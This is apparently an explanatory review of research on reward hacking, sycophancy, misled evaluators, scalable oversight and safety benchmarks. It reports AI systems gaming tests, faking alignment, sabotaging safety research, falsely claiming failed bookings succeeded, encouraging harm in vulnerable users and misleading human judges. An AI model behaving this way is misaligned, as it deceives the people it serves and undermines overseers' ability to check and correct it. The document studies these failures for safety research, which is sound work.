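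Of eight public models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The team then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples written by a stronger OpenAI model, which had cheated in roughly 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200. After that, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one cheated on 96% of puzzles. Their rate of legitimate solutions to the arithmetic puzzles stalled or fell. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat, so exposure to bad examples isn't enough by itself. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems, a wider effect than a falling score, though still within coding.

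The larger worry is that a model which learns to cheat on code might become untrustworthy in general. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training on one bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Anthropic reported such an effect in 2025. According to researchers who later tried to reproduce the result, models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic hadn't released the models or training details.

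The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar experiment on public models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contests that could be cheated. In one version, they told the models how they could cheat and asked them not to. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about the cheats.

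The models learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider misbehaviour was patchy. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could get more business from the firm by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. The worst model, which had both the planted articles and the descriptions, did this 71% of the time. Its average over all six tests was only 14.8%, and almost 12 of those points came from that one test. Two models never learned to cheat from the planted articles alone. With both versions combined, the largest model behaved significantly better than the models it was compared with. The researchers hand-picked most of the model versions they examined, at the point when cheating had peaked, and said they had also hand-picked their most alarming transcripts.

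Other results are similarly mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking and a version trained without them both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the first was more deceptive in narrower tests.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect. At Redwood Research, they trained Llama 3.3, a public model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail. Wider misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, didn't stop the cheating but kept wider misbehaviour close to the level of models that hadn't cheated.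 They noted that Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from the same technique.

They also tested whether a model could learn the reassuring idea earlier, from about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably and defended that opinion when challenged. After the same reinforcement learning, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. So a model can pass a long list of questions about its beliefs and still change during later training in ways its answers don't predict. The experiment used one model and short training runs, and another AI model judged the behaviour, so it shows that the effect can happen in a public model but not how common it is.

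### Who did the work, and for what reason

| Work | Where the researchers were based | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | To predict how far one can safely optimize against a reward model, which might help to avoid dangerous misalignment in future systems. They cited arguments that misalignment could be catastrophic. |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Cambridge and University College London | To make RLHF more reliable at lower cost than a bigger reward model. They did not present catastrophe as a reason. |
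| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Stanford, UMass Amherst and UT Austin | To understand why DPO and similar methods deteriorate. They did not present catastrophe as a reason. |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2026 | Michigan and Illinois; one has since moved to NVIDIA | To find out how cheating enters training, and to encourage better checks on training data. |
| Golechha and colleagues, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | To study behaviour that would be catastrophic in a dangerous future model. |
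| Jose and Stastny, 2026 | Redwood Research | To control how a model changes in later training, including training that a more capable model might resist. |

In these papers, the people who tied the problem to catastrophic risk worked at an AI company or a government safety institute. The university teams used the measurements but mostly didn't take up the concern about catastrophic risk. The most direct tests of whether cheating spreads into general misbehaviour came from Anthropic, the UK institute and Redwood, where people were already working on safety. Six papers can't show how common this pattern is in the wider literature, but these six give little support to the view that academic work on RLHF and DPO led researchers to study catastrophic risk.

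Some of the university authors had already worked on AI safety. David Krueger, the last author of the ensembles paper, had helped write a 2018 research agenda on aligning AI agents and a 2022 paper that defined reward hacking. He and Usman Anwar had also co-written Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF's problems a few months before. Thomas Coste, the first author, may have been new to safety, but if so, he joined a group that already knew the arguments. This history fits the common-cause view for the senior researchers, though the gateway view could still apply to a junior researcher like Coste.

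Two of the laboratories behind the 2024 DPO paper had funding from AI safety organizations as well as government grants. The Center for AI Safety supported Scott Niekum's laboratory in Massachusetts, whose full name includes the words "Safe, Correct, and Aligned". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, supported W. Bradley Knox's laboratory in Texas. A paper can therefore come from people with some connection to the safety community and still give only technical reasons for the research. Its introduction shows how they wanted to present the work, but is weaker evidence of what they privately thought.

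A keyword search for "catastrophe" would also wrongly count a paper by Khalifa and colleagues as research on catastrophic risk. They call reward hacking a form of misalignment and describe models that "catastrophically" cheat, but they mean that cheating took over the training run.

Defenders of the diversion view can argue that all of this work improves products, so it isn't evidence of interest in risk. For the overoptimization papers, that is mostly right. Coste and colleagues' ensembles gave better answers as well as more stable training. A company that sells a chatbot wants shorter answers when they are better, and a company that sells a coding assistant wants programs that work. Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should help, which is useful to any firm running RLHF. Under their formula, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds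 β × d × log k to the final score.

The reply is weaker for the experiments on wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting, for example, leaves a model cheating on its programming tasks and only stops the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. That doesn't help a customer who wants working code. Companies do have commercial reasons to avoid an assistant that frames its colleagues, so the motives still overlap, but a researcher who studies a remedy that doesn't fix the cheating must care about something other than code quality. The university papers on ensembles and DPO contain no remedy of that kind.

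## Research on sycophancy, misled evaluators and scalable oversight

Gao and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the truth, so the judge in their experiment was never wrong, but human judges often are. If people choose answers that please or convince them, training on their choices produces pleasing and convincing answers, and a larger reward model only reproduces their mistakes more accurately. Safety researchers worry about this because they expect people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. Academics who tune chatbots rely on human judges too, so their work might lead them to worry about supervising such systems.

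### Sycophancy in chatbots

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements might produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. One form of this is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using four tests:

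- They asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem, and mentioned that they liked or disliked it. The comments were warmer when they said they liked it, although the text was the same.
- They responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They offered a guess and said they weren't sure of it. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and Meta's Llama 2 lost the most.
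- They credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used the labels to predict which answer the human rater had picked. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

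In another test, the team collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user's mistake to answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the agreeable answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These percentages don't describe ordinary conversations, because the team picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts to imitate a model that is very good at flattery.

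Human feedback isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that training increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a similar analysis of three preference datasets, with a grader that also considered whether the user was right. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore encourage some flattery, but not uniformly.

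The sycophancy study came from existing safety research. Most of its authors worked at Anthropic, and they started from Cotra's warning. Mrinank Sharma was also a doctoral student at Oxford, and Tomasz Korbak was at the University of Sussex and FAR AI, a safety organisation. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, paid for part of Meg Tong's work. Some contributors came from universities, but none of this suggests that preference tuning had led them to the project.

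### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 sycophancy appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described users' reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

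OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

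OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

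A failure this public, with a cause that anyone who works on RLHF would recognise, might well have drawn academics towards safety. But they would have been reacting to a commercial product, as the common-cause view predicts, not to anything they had found while tuning models themselves.

### Training on users' approval

Five months before the rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and found worse behaviour than flattery. They argued that companies would be tempted to train on users' ratings because the ratings cost them nothing and satisfied users are good for business. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons between pairs. They started with Llama 3 8B, a public model that already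 had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

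Not all users would realistically reward such behaviour, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harm when talking to that 2% and to give the others appropriate advice. The simulated users' descriptions contained hints about their character, for example that a person relied heavily on the chatbot. The effect remained when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

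The researchers' remedies worked less well than they had hoped. Filling up to 75% of the training data with standard safety examples didn't reduce the harm much, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect. The harmful models often did no worse than the starting model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores were no different. The experiments didn't involve real users, and a company could probably notice the worst cases by reading conversations. Even so, a failure that affects a few people and leaves average scores unchanged could get past the kind of tests that OpenAI relied on.

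Marcus Williams was at MATS, and Micah Carroll and the senior author, Anca Dragan, were at the University of California, Berkeley. Carroll had already published on recommender systems that influence people to win their approval. He and Dragan had also co-written Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of RLHF's problems. These academics used preference tuning to study a danger, but they were interested in it before they ran the experiment.

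### Fooling real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to make a model deceptive, would produce answers that fooled human evaluators. They used PPO to train two public 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

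The researchers trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements on the same task, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

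They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The researchers knew the correct verdicts from careful, untimed work by other people.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of outputs that judges approved | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
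|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In the first row, judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before, so they weren't being lazy. The question-answering model had learned to invent convincing evidence, quote the passage selectively and keep its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed all of a judge's tests.

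Three minutes is little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so a judge with an hour would probably do better. The programming reward was also easy to exploit. But when the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused both problems.

The researchers worked at Tsinghua University (where the first author was based), Berkeley, New York University, George Washington University and Anthropic. Of these studies, this one is closest to what gateway supporters hope for, because most of the team were academics and the experiment was a standard RLHF run on small public models. The researchers warned that future systems might mislead people into "causing us to lose control unknowingly", and they hoped the demonstration would attract more researchers. They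 also cited Christiano's 2019 essay on how AI might go wrong. The paper carries out his plan of producing a failure on a small scale to recruit people, but he had the idea years before academics took up RLHF.

### Helping the judge

People who can't judge a model's answers may need the help that scalable oversight is meant to provide. In 2022 researchers couldn't study it directly, because no AI system broadly exceeded human ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design of Cotra's called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ordinary people then work with the model without help from the experts, who check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would try to get only sound medical advice from a model without consulting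 a doctor.

The Anthropic team used an answer key in place of experts. Participants answered hard exam questions and questions about stories that they had only five minutes to read. Alone, they got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right, and the model's best results were 66% and 67%. People who could chat with the model scored 75% and 77%, well short of the 90% and 93.5% estimated for experts. The team had removed one participant from each group of five for doing too well without help. It also showed people the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a system that knows more than its overseers. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model sounded confident.

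Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate in 2018, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested it at NYU with human debaters, many of them from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. A judge who put probability p on the correct answer after t extra rounds scored:

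log₂(p) − 0.05t

Another round was therefore worthwhile only if it made the judge sufficiently more confident in the right answer. An increase from 80% to 83% would just offset the penalty for the extra round.

For comparison, the researchers had judges question a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They designed this setup, called consultancy, as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person has to rate an expert who may be misleading them. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

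Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4 Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 sampled versions of each argument.

| Experts and judges | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | Near 50% at the start | 74% | 84% |
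| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. Khan and colleagues warned that their experts' only advantage over the judges was having read the story, while future systems may also reason better. The judges could trust the quotations because software checked them. Without that check, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which the team thought made them inclined to honesty, so the results may not apply to a model that tries to deceive.

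Later work has found smaller benefits from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when researchers moved from hidden stories to mathematics, coding and logic. It also points out that consultancy can look artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions an experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was showing the judge a separate case for each answer, so some of debate's benefit may come from hearing both sides.

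Results also vary with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments on scientific and technological discoveries with 507 people, and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate improved people's judgments, but its effect on AI judges was inconsistent. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which the two experts work through their disagreement together. It did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but slightly worse with stronger ones.

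The early work on sandwiching and debate came from a small network. Samuel Bowman, who held positions at NYU and Anthropic, co-wrote the sandwiching and debate papers and the studies of sycophancy and misled evaluators. Ethan Perez of Anthropic co-wrote all of these except the NYU debate paper. Akbir Khan was a doctoral student at University College London, funded by a British research council and the Effective Ventures Fund, and MATS paid two of his co-authors. Academics joined a research programme that Irving, Christiano and Cotra had already laid out. RLHF was the source of the problem these researchers studied, and of the baseline in the NYU experiment, but as far as their papers show, they had not worked on it before.

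### Weak supervisors and strong models

Another approach asks whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had closed:

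performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the large model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

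On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer when the models were trained as reward models for ChatGPT, and the researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably work badly for systems more capable than people. They warned that their test might be too easy because GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human text, with examples of performance at the level they were trying to bring out, whereas a superhuman system's knowledge might be harder to reach.

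Burns and colleagues presented the problem as potentially catastrophic, but made it easy for others to study. It suited universities because the experiments need no human participants and can use any pair of models, including small public ones. OpenAI also offered grants for such work. The first follow-up papers came quickly, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared within six months. It draws on an older literature about training models on unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues had described their problem as a special case of training on such labels.

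*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a student model's error must be lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the measured disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Intuitively, the student's departures from the teacher under those conditions are corrections. Training for too long can undo the gain because the student begins to copy the teacher's errors. The paper ends with a hope for "human-aligned AI systems" but mostly concerns error bounds.

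Researchers have since used the term "weak-to-strong" for other purposes. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses it for a method of training models with less labelled data, in which a weaker learner improves with help from a stronger source. This is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's set-up and is unrelated to overseeing superhuman systems, but a count of papers that mention weak-to-strong generalization would include it.

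OpenAI's paper probably brought new people to a problem that safety researchers cared about. But the theorists' background was in learning from unreliable labels rather than in RLHF or DPO.

### Is sycophancy a small case of deception?

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the GPT-4o episode "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's explanation to a company's report after an outage. There are good reasons for this view. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and a model can flatter people without having a goal of its own, just by repeating what earned good ratings. If the view is right, an academic who reduces sycophancy has made a better chatbot but learned little about loss of control.

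Others see sycophancy as an early, mild case of AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them. They argue that the same training process produces both, because it rewards what overseers approve of, and approval stops tracking the truth once overseers can't check the answers. Experiments support this argument. Wen and colleagues' evaluators tried as hard as before but did worse, and standard tests didn't detect the manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. Companies can't count on the market to correct sycophancy either, because GPT-4o's users helped cause it by rewarding answers they liked.

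The evidence is much weaker for deliberate deception. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that Anthropic had trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. The detector may have been too crude, or the model may have learned to argue persuasively without internally representing its claims as false. Either way, a model that misleads people as a by-product of training may differ from one that sets out to deceive them, and a remedy for one may not work on the other.

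Wen and colleagues argued that chatbot rankings may show progress that isn't real and that people may lose control of future systems. An academic can accept the first point without the second. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the rollback. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour, as it did for other safety risks, but kept its checks for cyberattacks and biological weapons in a separate category called "frontier risk".

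## Whether preference-tuning research measured safety or general ability

Academics who develop preference-tuning methods usually show progress by raising a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions marked in a standard way. If those scores mostly reflect a model's general ability, a paper can report better "alignment" without making anything safer. The best evidence for the diversion view is on this point.

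### Comparing safety benchmarks with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Their title is their word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety. They took three steps:

1. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.
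2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored lowest, at −7.56.

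For the third step they used Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. If only the top two of five models swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues reported their correlations as percentages and reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

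| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users vote for | 62.1% |
| AlpacaEval | Answers that an AI judge prefers | 59.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
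| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team called anything below 40% low. The three chat benchmarks at the top of the table, which researchers commonly use for preference alignment, were about as closely correlated with ability as the ability benchmarks were with one another. Sycophancy, by contrast, was worse in more capable models. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability.

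A high correlation with general ability means that a company could probably raise its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. MT-Bench scores correlated with training compute about as strongly (79.8%) as with ability. This suggests that scaling will improve the measured property anyway, though the property can still be valuable, as truthful answers are. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on problems that remain or get worse as models grow. A low correlation proves much less, because a benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

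These figures also compare different models, whereas someone testing a new training method compares versions of the same model. The Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, can be a fair way to compare two methods of improving one model's confidence estimates. Across chat models, though, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, because more capable models got more answers right. Academics who try several preference-tuning methods on the same starting model are comparing methods, so the MT-Bench figure doesn't show that their methods raise general ability. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers have tended to stop making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

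The team had some stake in the outcome because some members had helped create the jailbreak and weapons benchmarks, which did well in their analysis. But Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, had also helped create ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge whose scores had an 82.2% correlation with general ability.

Newer studies support the general pattern but show that it depends on how researchers score the answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found 48 of them usable. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models too similarly for the team to treat them as measuring different things. Safety benchmarks on the same topic often disagreed, and those on ethics and bias were more closely related to ability than to one another. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. The researchers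 cautioned that well-made benchmarks could still disagree on a topic such as bias, because it may have several parts.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Specificity, the share of safe records correctly called safe, correlated at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge looks like an ability test depends on which number a researcher reports. F1, the benchmark's headline measure, has a worse problem, because a program that called every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

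### What DPO's successors were tested on

Researchers soon published many variations on DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, at the University of Virginia and Princeton, compared several of them while introducing their own. SimPO drops DPO's comparison with the starting model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

score = (β / length) × log π(answer)

loss = −log σ(score(preferred) − score(rejected) − γ)

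The margin γ makes training continue until the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a comfortable amount. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The preferred answer has the lower total, partly because it has more tokens, but its average per token is better, −0.8 against −1.0. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the model already ranks the two answers correctly, but the loss is still about 0.74, so training widens the gap. When Meng and colleagues left out the division by length, their model wrote longer and worse answers.

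The main comparison used three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a model's answer is better than one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and works similarly. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a version of GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. The table shows results for one of the four set-ups, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

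| Method | How it differs from DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 8.4% | 6.3 |
| DPO | | 15.1% | 7.3 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 11.8% | 7.2 |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad | 13.1% | 7.0 |
| ORPO | Trains on good examples and preferences together, without a starting model for comparison | 14.7% | 7.3 |
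| SimPO | Uses average log-probability and a margin | 21.5% | 7.3 |

Meng and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. They opened their paper by describing learning from human feedback as a way to make models "helpful, honest, and harmless", but their three main benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions, which is mostly a measure of helpfulness. In all four set-ups, other AI models had also chosen the preferred answers in the training data, so people did not directly make those choices or do the marking.

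Other researchers applied the same family of methods to narrower tasks. *MDPO* (2025) adapts DPO to mathematical reasoning, *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) covers recommendation systems, and *MR-Align* (2025) covers factual accuracy. These examples can't show how often preference researchers measure safety. The first DPO paper did use Anthropic's comparisons, which came from a project to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

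AI judges also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval's corrected win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote the shortest answers among the leading models that Meng and colleagues listed, won 29.1% of the time before the correction and 40.5% after it. Llama 3 8B, which wrote some of the longest, rose only from 25.3% to 26.0%. Without the correction, then, a researcher could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

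Response length doesn't fully explain high scores from AI judges. After SimPO training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-corrected win rate of 72.4%, against 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It is hard to believe that the small model was more capable. When real users voted on Chatbot Arena, SimPO moved the Gemma model from 36th place to 25th, a real but more modest improvement. Preference tuning can apparently raise a model's scores from an AI judge without making it much more capable. This weakens the claim that DPO papers were research on general ability, though higher scores from a judge don't make a model safer either.

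The three benchmarks may also agree because of a shared AI judge. Desai and colleagues analyzed tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared an AI judge, but not if they shared a topic. If the same is true of chat benchmarks, winning on all three gives a method less independent support than it seems to.

### What "alignment" came to mean

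Many preference researchers use "alignment" to mean fitting human preferences well. *MR-Align* describes preference alignment as matching a model's answers to human preference so that they "conform to human expectations". *KTO* (2024) calls the formulas that methods like DPO minimise "alignment objectives".

Ren and colleagues set out the case against this usage. Developers reduce human values to preferences, and then to preferences about business tasks such as completing code or editing copy. Ren and colleagues called the result "business alignment". People also prefer some things they later regret, and sometimes want to harm others, so a perfect fit with preferences could still be bad. And since people prefer competent help, training a model to satisfy them overlaps with making it smarter. The paper also listed counterarguments, including that what a model can do is different from how easily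 people can direct it. Ren and colleagues distrusted verbal arguments on both sides and thought measurements should settle the matter.

They also suggested that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to please funders, and that people accept work as safety research because a well-known safety team did it. They didn't measure how often either happens. The first could affect any university laboratory that applies for safety funding, while the second would mainly affect the companies and safety groups.

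*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment in terms of worst-case behavior. By this definition, a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable, because the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. An average win rate gives almost no information about that 0.1%. Navaie checked ten alignment papers, including four on RLHF. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone and is still working on a larger sample, so these numbers are preliminary.

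Researchers in AI ethics object for another reason. *Mind the Gap!* describes them as asking whose values a system serves, while safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a problem of control. A benchmark that averages strangers' votes addresses neither concern. Whether a count of safety papers includes preference tuning also depends on which definition of alignment is used.

### Whether preference tuning is still safety work

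Defenders of preference tuning can point out that companies also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Ren and colleagues' own figures give this some support. Among base models, which haven't had chat training, ability had a correlation of −65.5% with resisting direct harmful requests, so more capable models were more likely to help. Among chat models, the correlation was only −18.2%. Chat training, which often includes teaching models to refuse, may have weakened the link between ability and helping with harmful requests, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

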